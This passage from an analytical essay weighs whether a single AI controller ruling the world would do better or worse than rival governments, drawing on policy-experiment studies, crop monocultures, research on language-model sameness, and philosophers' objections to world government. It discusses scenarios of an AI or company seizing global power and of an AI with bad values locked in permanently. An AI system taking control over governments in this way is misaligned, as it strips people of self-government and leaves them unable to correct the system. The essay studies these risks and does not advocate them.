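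A prediction can come true even when people respond to it. Imagine that whenever a controller forecasts that *x*% of drivers will use a bridge, (90 − *x*/2)% of them do. If it forecasts 80%, some drivers avoid the crowd and only 50% turn up. If it forecasts 60%, the forecast is correct. But the controller can find this correct forecast only if it knows how drivers respond, which it has to learn by watching them. It may have to learn this again when drivers change their habits.

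So even a brilliant controller would have to keep trying policies and observing the results. A single government can do this too, so the need to experiment does not require several governments. Trivedi and colleagues mainly criticise AI systems developed using a fixed record of the past, and a controller that kept learning after it took power would avoid part of their criticism.

Another argument would apply even if the controller's predictions were perfect. Open legal procedures let people contest a decision and reveal things that only they know. If a controller skips these procedures, people may regard its decisions as illegitimate even when they are correct, and may resist or evade them. People who distrust the controller would also give it worse information, which would partly bring back Hayek's problem that a central planner lacks the knowledge spread among individuals.

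### Who pays for the trial?

Brandeis assumed that some state would be willing to try a new policy first. In 1980, the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman argued that politicians who want to be re-elected often have reason to let another state take the risk and then copy whatever works. According to Wiseman and Owen's *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, the "mythology of state laboratories" still dominates debate about American federalism, even though this problem is increasingly recognized.

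Callander and Harstad's model shows how large the temptation to wait for a neighbour's results can be. Suppose a new health policy costs a state 0.3 to try and has a 40% chance of success, and success is worth 1. A state on its own should try it, since the expected benefit of 0.4 exceeds the cost. Now suppose an identical neighbour is already running a trial. The state's own trial makes a difference only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, so its expected benefit falls to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. This is less than the cost, so the state waits. But both states could use a success, so the trial would have been worth 0.48 to them together, more than its cost of 0.3.

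Differences between states reduce this temptation. A state that adopts a policy poorly suited to it loses something even if the policy works. Once the loss from adopting the neighbour's policy reaches 0.375, both states run trials. Callander and Harstad find that if the states are somewhat more alike than that, each deliberately tries a policy its neighbour would dislike, even if it likes the policy less itself, so that the neighbour has to run its own trial. Both would be better off if each tried the policy it liked best, and better off still if they moved their policies closer together. Some of the variety among rival governments may therefore result from their rivalry and benefit nobody.

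Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, notes that local governments ignore what others could learn from their experiments, whereas a central government should take this into account. In his model, centralisation produces more innovation when the local governments are much alike. But he also found that free-riding can sometimes increase the number of local experiments, so neither arrangement always produces more innovation.

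Callander and Harstad examine a mixed arrangement, in which states run their own trials but know that a central government will later impose one policy on all of them. The states then compete to have their own policy chosen, so both states in the example run trials once the loss from adopting the other's policy reaches 0.3, rather than 0.375. If trials succeed more than half the time, the prospect of a single policy instead discourages trials, because even a state with a successful policy may have to give it up. Imposing one policy also harms states that would have been better off keeping their own.

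In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander says the constant struggle over power between the states and Washington "is what creates the right incentives for experimentation". A controller with undisputed authority would end that struggle, but it might not need those incentives to experiment well. Strumpf assumed that the centre must use the same policy everywhere. Callander and Harstad assumed a centre that steps in only after the trials are over, and they acknowledge that a benevolent and powerful one could order the best set of experiments. These models help explain why ordinary central governments may learn too little, but they give almost no reason to expect the same of an ideal controller.

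### What do American states copy?

For the laboratories to be useful, states also have to copy the policies that work. A 2006 study of children's health insurance programmes by the political scientist Craig Volden found some evidence that they do. States were more likely to imitate other states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. Callander and Harstad note that these successes spread mainly between similar states, so a good policy did not necessarily reach every state that could have used it.

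*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) covers a much broader sample of 602 policies that the 48 contiguous states adopted between the 1950s and 2020. Larger and richer states were no more likely to adopt a policy first. California led most often, but Connecticut, a much smaller state, was also near the top, while Texas and Florida were in the middle.

To find out which states others followed, the researchers looked at every state that had not yet adopted a policy and checked whether the states most like it had adopted the policy more often than chance would predict. They measured likeness by distance, by population and economy, by voting in presidential elections, and by which party controlled the state government. The table shows some of their estimates, converted to odds ratios. A figure of 1.5 means that a state's odds of adopting a policy in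 a given year were 1.5 times as high when similar states had adopted it far more often than chance would predict as when they had adopted it about as often as chance would predict.

| States that had already adopted the policy | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby states | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| States that voted alike | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| States fully controlled by the same party | no consistent effect | 1.9 |

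If the typical adoption rate is 5% a year, odds 1.9 times as high raise it to about 9%. Until the 1990s, the best predictor of what a state would do next was what nearby states had done, but since 2000 it has been what states run by the same party have done.

Voters might have caused this by becoming more divided. But the estimated influence of party control hardly fell when DellaVigna and Kim accounted for voters' policy opinions and migration between states. They also found that since 1990, when one party gained control of the governorship and both houses of a state legislature, the state became about two percentage points more likely to adopt a policy that fitted the party's leanings, and no more likely to adopt a neutral one. Between 1950 and 1989, gaining such control made no difference.

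Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, is an example. When it began in 1966, a state's politics did not predict how soon the state joined. When the Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid in the 2010s, the federal government at first paid the whole cost for newly eligible people and later 90% of it. Republican states still refused or were slow to accept, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited.

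These results do not show that states ignore evidence, because DellaVigna and Kim could not tell how well most of the 602 policies worked, and a party's states may copy one another partly because they trust one another's reports. But among the policies economists had evaluated, party mattered for the spread of both effective and ineffective ones. If a mistake can spread through every state one party controls, fifty state governments give much less protection against error than fifty independent trials would. These states share two national parties, however, so sovereign countries with their own parties might copy more widely.

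### Trials run from Beijing

China is the closest we have to a real test of policy experiments run by a central government. Since the 1980s, its government has tried out most major reforms in selected places, often in several waves, before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. Officials call this going "from point to surface". Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 such experiments, which 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. About 54% became national policy.

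In about 81% of these experiments, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out, although the commission that oversees many of the experiments says the sites should be fairly representative of the country. Officials' ambitions explain part of this. Local leaders with better prospects of promotion took on more experiments, and taking part in a successful one was associated with a 22% higher chance of promotion. Ministries assigned about 29% more experiments to provinces where their minister had previously worked. The government also avoided places with recent unrest. Wang and Yang estimate that conflicting incentives within the hierarchy account for nearly half of the bias towards richer places.

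Once a trial began, local governments tried to make it succeed. They spent about 5% more on the policy area being tested, and leaders with stronger hopes of promotion increased spending most. Other places did not increase their spending in this way when the policy later reached them.

The central government did not fully correct for any of this. To show this, Wang and Yang looked for lucky events that could improve a trial's results but had nothing to do with the policy's merits. One was a windfall from land sales, caused by the local terrain and national interest rates. If a county's land revenue doubled for this reason during a trial, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Another was the arrival of a more ambitious local leader halfway through the trial, which could raise the chance by about seven points. In the version published in 2025, they describe the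 central government as "not fully sophisticated" in its reading of results.

As a result, when policies went national, their average effect on economic growth was 74% smaller than at the test sites. Places that resembled the test sites gained most, so policies chosen this way tended to favour richer regions.

One reform, which gave counties more control over their budgets, helped richer counties and hurt poorer ones. Wang and Yang calculate that extending it to the whole country would have produced no net gain. Its early trials were mostly in richer counties, so they would have made it look like a success. Later rounds included many poorer counties, and the government ended the experiment in 2015 without making it national. A programme with a biased choice of trial sites can still avoid a mistake if it continues long enough and reaches different kinds of places.

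The Chinese system largely overcame the problem that worried Rose-Ackerman, because the centre rewarded officials for running trials and they competed to do so. But the same rewards gave them a reason to exaggerate. An AI controller could remove some of these faults quite easily. It could choose sites at random and forbid extra spending, and it would not owe favours to a province, as an official who once worked there might. It might also be better than a ministry at discounting results that were due to luck.

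A single AI controller would find it harder than rival governments do to stop its subordinates from telling it what it wanted to hear. The people or AI systems running its policy trials would depend on it for approval, and no rival government would have an interest in exposing their failures. Independent governments exaggerate their successes too, but foreign critics are free to point this out.

Wang and Yang's study is good evidence that central control of experiments can bias what a government learns, but it does not show whether rival governments would have learned more. Wang and Yang did not compare China with a country that ran no experiments, or examine what several independent Chinese governments would have learned. Many scholars think these trials played an important part in China's economic rise, and a programme can misjudge many policies and still do better than guessing.

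### Did division make Europe inventive?

Mill thought Europe progressed because no nation managed to force its own path on the others, and several economic historians have developed versions of this claim. Eric Jones thought a system of rival states protected Europe from stagnation, because no ruler could stop change everywhere. Joel Mokyr argued that political division created a competitive market for ideas, and that this market made the Industrial Revolution possible. Walter Scheidel agreed that division kept rulers from stopping innovation, and added that military competition forced them to improve their institutions.

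Some well-known cases fit this account. Portugal turned Columbus down before Spain paid for his voyage. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, he published his last great book in the Dutch city of Leiden. His judges may have sincerely believed they were protecting people from a dangerous error, and a benevolent controller could believe the same of a new idea. Galileo's book survived because the judges' authority did not extend to Leiden. Under a controller with authority everywhere, people with unpopular ideas would depend on its tolerance.

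Cases like these are easy to collect, but they do not show that division caused Europe's success. Something else about Europeans may have made them both inventive and hard to unite. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) makes this less likely by showing that geography alone could have kept Europe divided.

The researchers covered a map of the world's land with 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of about a day's walk, and made every hexagon an independent state in 1000 BCE. In each five-year period, neighbouring hexagons might fight, and were more likely to if their land was fertile. The state with more productive land in total was more likely to win, but mountains, extreme temperatures and seas made conquest harder. Hexagons on the border of a state could also break away. They ran the simulation to 1500 CE thirty times.

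Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region's territory and adding the results. A region under one state scores 1, and a region divided equally among five scores 0.2. By 1500 in their simulations, China usually scored close to 1, while Europe was still at about 0.2. Removing the barriers of terrain, sea and climate let Europe unify, though a few centuries later than China. Making all land equally productive while keeping the barriers hardly changed the original result. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when the researchers made both changes.

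The simulation contains no inventions, so it cannot show what division led to. Division alone was clearly not enough to produce Europe's success. Southeast Asia was also divided, though into many small and fragile states, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that the medium size of Europe's states may have mattered. Europe was divided for about a thousand years after the fall of Rome before it clearly overtook China. If division caused Europe's success, it did so slowly or in combination with something else, such as printing or Atlantic trade.

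Rivalry between European states also did enormous harm. The Thirty Years' War alone killed millions of people in the seventeenth century, and the rivalry later led to the First World War. European states also competed overseas, where conquest and the slave trade destroyed many other societies. Any fair account of what humanity gained from European rivalry has to include these losses. They matter even to someone who cares only about cultural diversity, because many of the destroyed societies had cultures found nowhere else.

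Unified China achieved a great deal. People developed paper under the Han dynasty and printed books from carved wooden blocks under the Tang. The Sui emperors built the Grand Canal to link the north with the rice-growing south, and the Qing state kept huge grain stores against famine in the eighteenth century. Chinese governments chose many officials by written examination for over a thousand years. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think this system produced an efficient bureaucracy for a pre-industrial society but could not have produced a scientific revolution, partly because examinations on the Confucian classics made it easier to suppress ideas that challenged the established order.

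Chinese history also supports the case for rivalry, however. Confucius and many other great Chinese philosophers lived when rival states were competing for advisers, before the first emperor united the country in 221 BCE. Song dynasty China, where people developed gunpowder weapons and movable type, bordered powerful rival empires. But the Song example also shows that a large unified state can be very inventive while it still has rival neighbours.

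The history supports, at most, the claim that division can protect new ideas from a ruler who would suppress them. A benevolent controller could try to provide the same protection without the wars by banning armies but otherwise leaving hundreds of governments free to publish, trade, tax and experiment. If Mokyr is right, much of Europe's advantage might survive for as long as the controller kept to this arrangement.

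Scheidel's argument is more troubling for a minimal controller. European rulers developed better ways to tax, borrow and bargain with parliaments largely because they had to pay for armies. A ban on war would prevent deaths, but it would also remove that pressure. Competition for residents, trade or prestige might replace it, but nobody has seen independent governments compete for centuries without the prospect of war.

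## Is a uniform civilization more fragile?

A civilization in which everyone relied on the same institutions could be in danger even if those institutions were the best anyone had found, because a hidden flaw would affect everyone at once. The usual comparison is with *monoculture*, growing one kind of crop over a large area.

### Potatoes and maize

Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of old tubers, so each plant is normally a genetic copy of its parent. In the early 1840s, the Irish poor mostly grew one high-yielding variety, the Lumper, and about three million people ate little else. According to *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes*, observers first detected potato blight in Belgium at the end of June 1845, and it spread to the British Isles that summer. The famine that followed in Ireland killed around a million people, and even more emigrated.

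Other potatoes failed along with the Lumper. *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage* compared the genomes of 11 preserved specimens of the blight organism with those of 15 modern strains, and concluded that a single strain caused the whole epidemic. Since that strain ruined crops across much of Europe, the continent's other potatoes evidently shared the Lumper's weakness. Ireland suffered most because so many people there could afford no other food, so a second affordable food would have helped them much more than a second kind of potato. Government policy made the suffering worse. Ireland went on exporting grain, and in 1847 the British government closed soup kitchens that had been feeding about three million people a day.

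The American maize epidemic of 1970 began with a labour-saving improvement. Companies produce hybrid seed by crossing two lines of maize, and they have to stop one line from pollinating itself. They used to pay workers to pull off its tassels, which carry the pollen. In the 1960s, they switched to plants with *Texas cytoplasm*, which is inherited from the mother plant and makes the pollen sterile. By 1970, 85 to 90% of American maize had it.

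Then a fungus that had previously done little damage gave rise to a new race, which produced a toxin these plants were unusually sensitive to. Haridas, González and colleagues (2023), in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, found evidence that this race arose only once, from a single genetic event. The new race destroyed about 15% of the crop, at a cost of a billion dollars (Bruns 2017, *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*).

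American farmers had been planting many different hybrids from competing companies. The hybrids differed in many genes, but most shared the one component that the toxin attacked.

The epidemic lasted only one season because seed companies could return to ordinary cytoplasm and pay people to remove tassels again. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) disputes the common view that breeders blundered, and attributes the epidemic mainly to bad luck. But even if each company made a sensible decision, together they exposed almost the whole crop to the same danger.

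### Number and independence

A formula shows how much a shared weakness matters. Suppose *n* societies have equally variable harvests, each with variance *v*. Let *r* be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their bad years are unrelated and 1 if they always have bad years together. The variance of the average harvest is then

*v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

The table shows this as a percentage of the variance of a single society's harvest.

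| Number of societies | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 30% | 80% |

If societies are equally variable and the fortunes of every pair have correlation *r*, adding more societies can never bring the variance of their average below *r* times the variance of a single society. Two independent societies therefore have a steadier average than a thousand whose fortunes have a correlation of 0.8. A controller with a thousand provinces might get little protection from their number if all of them depended on its judgement.

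Experiments on grassland support the idea that diverse systems are more stable. The ecologists David Tilman and John Downing followed 207 plots in Minnesota through a severe drought in the late 1980s. Plots with many species lost about half of their plant growth, while those with the fewest lost about nine-tenths. Critics pointed out that many of the plots with few species had lost the others because researchers had fertilised them, and the fertiliser might also have made them more vulnerable to drought.

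Tilman and other colleagues later avoided this problem by planting 168 plots with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species chosen at random. They measured a plot's stability by dividing its average yearly growth over a decade by the standard deviation of that growth. Plots with 16 species were about 70% more stable than plots with one. Individual species fluctuated more in the diverse plots, but when some did badly, others often did better.

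In 1972, the theoretical ecologist Robert May reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. He modelled *S* species, each of which would return to its normal numbers if left alone. Each species affected any other with probability *C*, and the effects were random, with a typical strength of *s*. May found that a large community almost certainly recovers from a small disturbance if *s*√(*SC*) is below 1, and almost certainly does not if it is above 1. With 100 species, *C* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.3, the value is 0.95, so the community is stable. With 200 species and the same *C* and *s*, the value is 1.34, so the community is unstable.

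The two results are compatible because Tilman measured the total growth of a plot, while May asked whether every species would return to its usual numbers. Variety could likewise help humanity survive even if individual societies rose and fell more often. In May's model, strong connections also make a community less stable. In 1914, a crisis in the Balkans became a world war because alliances tied the great powers together, and adding more powers to those alliances would not have made Europe safer. May noted that a community is more likely to be stable if its interactions fall into separate blocks, which is closer to what defenders of independent societies have in mind.

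### When one failure is enough

Suppose ten independent societies each have a 10% chance of collapsing this century. The chance that all ten collapse is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If they were so alike that they could only collapse together, the chance would be 10%. The expected number of collapses is one in both cases, but independence makes it almost certain that at least one society will survive to help the others recover.

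However, the chance that at least one of the ten independent societies collapses is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. This might be acceptable if the damage stayed local. But if any collapse would release a disease that killed everyone, the ten societies would face a 65% chance of extinction, compared with 10% for a single uniform civilization.

Most dangers lie between these extremes. Let *q* be the proportion of collapses that would kill everyone. The ten societies' risk of extinction is about 1 − (1 − 0.1*q*)<sup>10</sup>, which reaches 10% when *q* is about 0.105. With these numbers, independence is safer only if fewer than about one collapse in ten would kill everyone. The threshold would be lower if a controller were less likely to collapse than an ordinary society.

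Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to think *q* could rise. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have built one from glass, metal and a battery.

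Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

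Diversity of motives is therefore part of the danger, but Bostrom doubts that making people more alike would reduce it much. If a weapon is destructive and easy enough to make, a single person could cause a catastrophe. He suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%. Changing motives would help more when the danger comes from a few powerful states, for example because a new weapon gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first.

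Bostrom thinks the world might need extremely effective policing to stop individuals. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software checks for suspicious activity. The system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Some states might refuse to adopt it, so global governance might also be needed to make them.

This is an argument for a minimal controller, but even a minimal controller might unintentionally reduce diversity if it watched everybody. Bostrom warns that people under constant surveillance might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". He also calls a world government a single point of failure, because a government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow experiments with alternatives. He leaves open which dangers are greater.

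### Could a controller notice and adapt?

A controller could respond to a threat, unlike a field of maize, which cannot replace its own cytoplasm when a new fungus arrives. The controller might also respond much faster than today's governments do. It could monitor every region, send help where needed, and keep alternatives in reserve, as seed banks do.

The recovery from the 1970 epidemic shows how important those reserves would be. Seed companies could switch back because they still had maize with ordinary cytoplasm. A controller that had replaced every local form of government would have only written descriptions of them to fall back on, and nobody with experience running them.

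The controller would also have to recognise the problem in time. Bruns notes that the harmful fungus was discovered in the Philippines in 1961, eight years before it appeared in the main American maize region. American companies kept using Texas cytoplasm anyway. The early warning that variety provides helps only if somebody acts on it, and a controller that collected reports from everywhere could do better than the companies.

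A controller would find it harder to notice its own mistakes, because a bad measure of success would mislead it about every region at once. In the formula, its decisions would push *r* towards 1 wherever they applied. A minimal controller would make fewer such decisions, but they would include those about weapons and war, where a mistake could be fatal.

Engineers often address this problem by giving important systems independent backups. A controller could be a committee of separately developed AIs, each able to veto the others, but this would help only if their mistakes were independent.

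### Hanson on cultural drift

Uniformity might also weaken a civilization slowly. In *Our Big Oops*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that this has already begun. He thinks humanity owes its success to cultural evolution, in which people copy one another and badly adapted cultures disappear. This works only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and in the cultures themselves.

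Hanson thinks these conditions held three hundred years ago, when there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine or disease often destroyed a culture that adopted harmful customs, and its neighbours replaced it. Since then, he argues, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into one dominant culture shared by the world's elites. The economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and cultures hardly ever die.

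Hanson thinks machines and business methods still improve quickly because people can easily try a new one without waiting for everyone else. But one person can't easily change a shared norm about marriage or status, so norms like these could get worse for generations without anything to correct them. His main example is falling birth rates, which he thinks could eventually shrink the world's population and economy.

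The example is weaker evidence than he suggests. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in countries as different as South Korea, Iran and Italy. A shared world culture could be the cause, but so could the effects of contraception, education and city life on several different cultures.

Hanson expects small religious groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double about every twenty years, to dominate the world within a few centuries if present trends continue. At that rate, 400,000 Amish would become about 13 billion in three hundred years. That assumes that fifteen generations of children stay in the group and keep having large families while the world around them changes completely.

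A more basic objection is that a custom can help a society spread without being good. Conquest and slavery helped some societies replace others. Hanson replies that a lineage must survive to achieve anything else. This is a good reason to care about survival, but it does not make survival a measure of which surviving culture is best.

By Hanson's reasoning, a benevolent controller would probably make cultural drift worse, because it would prevent the wars and famines that remove badly adapted cultures. It could try to replace natural selection by discouraging harmful norms, if it could identify them, but Hanson thinks this would require very radical changes. He does not claim to have an attractive alternative. Dividing the world into small, isolated groups would greatly slow innovation, and he acknowledges that bringing back poverty, war and disease would cause severe harm.

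### Similar answers from rival AI models

Computer scientists have borrowed the farming term "monoculture" to describe many organisations relying on the same software. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed that employers who rank job applicants with a shared algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's own assessors and nothing unexpected happens. When two employers share a ranking, whichever hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If that employer used its own assessors instead, it could often still hire their first choice, who may be someone the algorithm underrated.

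The total loss may be small, however. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose in this way, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. A small total loss could still be serious for the people who bear it. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that sharing training data made different systems fail the same individuals more often. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually apply to another, but this helps little if every employer's software makes the same mistake.

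In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar lack of independence in what language models write. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and used these lists to calculate how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum.

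When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to advertise a phone case, a Chinese model and an American one used several of the same phrases. The companies behind these models compete, as the American seed companies did, but competition has not been enough to make their products independent. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may add less diversity than people expect, which is a problem for the idea of a controller made of several AIs.

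*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers are less impressive than they look. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, their similarity was above 0.8 in 20 to 32% of cases. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

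Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original study's best-known example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In answers from 43 of the original models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. This refutes the description, but it also means the answers were even less varied than two equal groups would be.

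The models may be no more repetitive than human writers, who have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither study measured how varied human answers to the same requests would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 newer models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

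Experiments on whether AI makes people's ideas more alike give mixed results. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported on about 300 people who wrote very short stories, some with ideas from an AI model. Readers judged the AI-assisted stories more creative on average, but those stories were also more like one another. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with more than 800 participants, who each saw ideas from earlier participants before suggesting their own, so the effects could build up over time. Seeing many AI-generated ideas made the group's ideas more diverse, though no more creative.

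In a 2025 experiment, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, with and without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles and saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians. This is one small experiment, but it suggests that a shared assistant can spread one culture's habits even when nobody intends it to.

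It may soon be difficult to measure how people write without AI. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial to collect human answers for comparison, they suspected that language models had written most of them, so they left the results out.

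## Do the objections to a world state apply to an AI?

Philosophers were arguing about world government centuries before anyone thought of putting an AI in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) quotes Dante's argument that a universal monarch would keep the peace, because a ruler who possessed everything would have nothing left to desire. Most later philosophers were less hopeful, but they had human governments in mind, and some of their objections depend on weaknesses that an AI would not share.

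### Kant's soulless despotism

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred many independent states, even at the risk of war, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

The point about distance is the easiest to answer. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö (2019), in *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, replies that if some laws work badly on a global scale, a world government should leave those matters alone. An AI controller might not have the problem, because it could apply the same law in Lima and Lagos at the same moment, whereas governors in Kant's day waited months for letters from distant provinces. But the despotism Kant described ends because it cannot hold its territory together, so an AI despotism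 without that weakness might not end.

Scholars disagree about whether Kant rejected every world state. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that he opposed a world state only if some states forced it on others. Kant called a world republic the "positive idea" that reason demands, and a voluntary league of states its "negative surrogate". On Kleingeld's reading, he had a good reason to start with the league. For Kant, people with no government gain by forming one, even a bad one, but existing states already have laws. If they could force one another into a union, the strongest would set the terms and might destroy the institutions through which other peoples govern themselves. Coercion would be wrong even for a people's own good, because people who want to be rid of their despot may not want to join this union.

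Bo Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), answers that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now, and that Kant conceded that states usually began in violence. Fang concludes that Kant's reasons count against even a voluntary world republic. Both readings have some support. In 1793, Kant warned of "the most fearful despotism" and added that it had happened in states that had grown too large, which is a point about size. In 1795, he wrote about one power overgrowing the others, which sounds more like conquest. Kleingeld and Fang are also partly discussing different things, since she has in mind a federation whose member states survive, and he is mainly concerned with a single state.

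If Kleingeld is right, whether Kant's objection applies to an AI controller depends on how the controller came to power. A company that used its lead in AI to subdue every government would wrong the citizens of existing democracies, even if its AI treated them well afterwards. The objection would not apply to a controller that every state had freely accepted.

Fang's reading of Kant counts more strongly against a benevolent controller. He thinks Kant relied more on public argument than on a constitution to restrain rulers. In a world state, the important decisions would be so remote and abstract that most people would lose interest in them. Fang cites research finding that people take part less in politics in larger communities. He doubts that technology would help, because rulers usually have more reason to use it than their subjects do.

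An AI controller could explain its decisions to anyone who asked, in any language. But people may see little point in arguing with a ruler that knows far more than they do and has already considered their objection. Kant called a government that treats its subjects like children, and decides for them how they should be happy, "the greatest despotism thinkable". A benevolent controller that managed people's lives would be uncomfortably close to this. A minimal controller would be much less so, because people would still have governments of their own to argue about. Fang rightly replies that criticising a local government does little to restrain the power above it, but this matters less when that power makes fewer decisions.

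Kant also thought the danger of war moderated despotism, because a ruler with rivals needs wealth and people do not produce much without some freedom. A world ruler has no rivals, and an AI controller might not even need productive subjects, since machines could do the work. It might still leave people free because it cared about them, but it would have no other reason to.

### Civil war, citizenship and tyranny

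The political philosopher John Rawls adopted Kant's warning in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), writing that a world government would be either "a global despotism" or a "fragile empire" that regions kept trying to leave. Kleingeld complains that Rawls cited Kant instead of discussing a federal world government on its merits. In *The Universal Republic* (2024), Mathias Koenig-Archibugi makes a similar complaint about political theorists more generally.

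Koenig-Archibugi tested the prediction. As he explains in Democracy Without Borders' *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, he trained a machine-learning algorithm on data from nearly two hundred countries to find which features predict that a democracy will survive, then applied the resulting models to an imaginary state with the whole world's mixture of religions, languages and incomes. Its predicted chance of remaining democratic was about the same as the average for countries that have been democratic at some point since 1900.

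This is better evidence than Kant's authority. But every country in the data had other countries around it, so the data cannot show how a democracy would fare if there were no others. The result also has little bearing on an AI controller that does not hold elections.

Rawls's fragile empire is not much of a danger under an AI controller, because a singleton can by definition defeat any rebellion. But the regions might want independence as much as before and only lack the means to fight for it, which leaves Rawls's other possibility, despotism.

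Hannah Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany and wrote a study of totalitarianism, thought a world state would be "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny". She added that it would be "the end of all citizenship", because a citizen is "a citizen among citizens of a country among countries" (quoted in E-International Relations). She believed that politics needs plurality, which a single sovereign state would remove.

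Citizenship probably doesn't require other countries. If a plague killed everyone outside New Zealand, New Zealanders would still vote, sue one another and argue about taxes. Arendt's phrase "a citizen among citizens" suggests a stronger objection to an AI controller. The people of a world republic would share power with one another, but nobody would be a fellow citizen of the AI that had the final say. Under a minimal controller, people could still be citizens of their own countries, though those countries could no longer decide on war and peace.

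The political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected a world government to pursue its own interests at other people's expense, as he thought all governments do. Officials want promotions, bigger budgets and jobs for their relatives, and an AI might want none of these. Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton must have the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. Waltz's reasoning therefore fails for a benevolent AI, but it still applies to people who use an AI to rule.

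The legal scholar Ilya Somin is more worried about how long a world government would last. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. He puts the risk over a century at 37%, but that is the chance that the democracy survives (0.99<sup>100</sup>). The risk of dictatorship is about 63%.

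Human governments face this risk again with every crisis and change of leader. An AI whose values never changed would face most of it at the start. If there were a 10% chance that its makers had given it bad values, that risk would still be 10% after a thousand years. This is an advantage over Somin's democracy only if the AI's values are the right ones and can stay fixed for that long, and nobody knows whether they can.

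### Walzer on groups and global arrangements

The political theorist Michael Walzer (1999), in *International Society*, thought a world state would endanger groups more than individuals. It would need its citizens' loyalty to last, and it would need a political culture of its own to win that loyalty. Walzer did not see how such a culture could accommodate today's range of religions and ways of life. Even a tolerant world state would insist on ruling everyone from the centre, which would threaten communities that can pass on their way of life only by keeping apart.

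An AI controller might not need anyone's loyalty. Human governments depend on people who pay their taxes, obey when no police officer is watching and agree to fight. A controller with enough machines could keep the peace even if people hardly thought about the controller, so it would not need to build loyalty by teaching every child the same history, and it could let a strict sect live apart.

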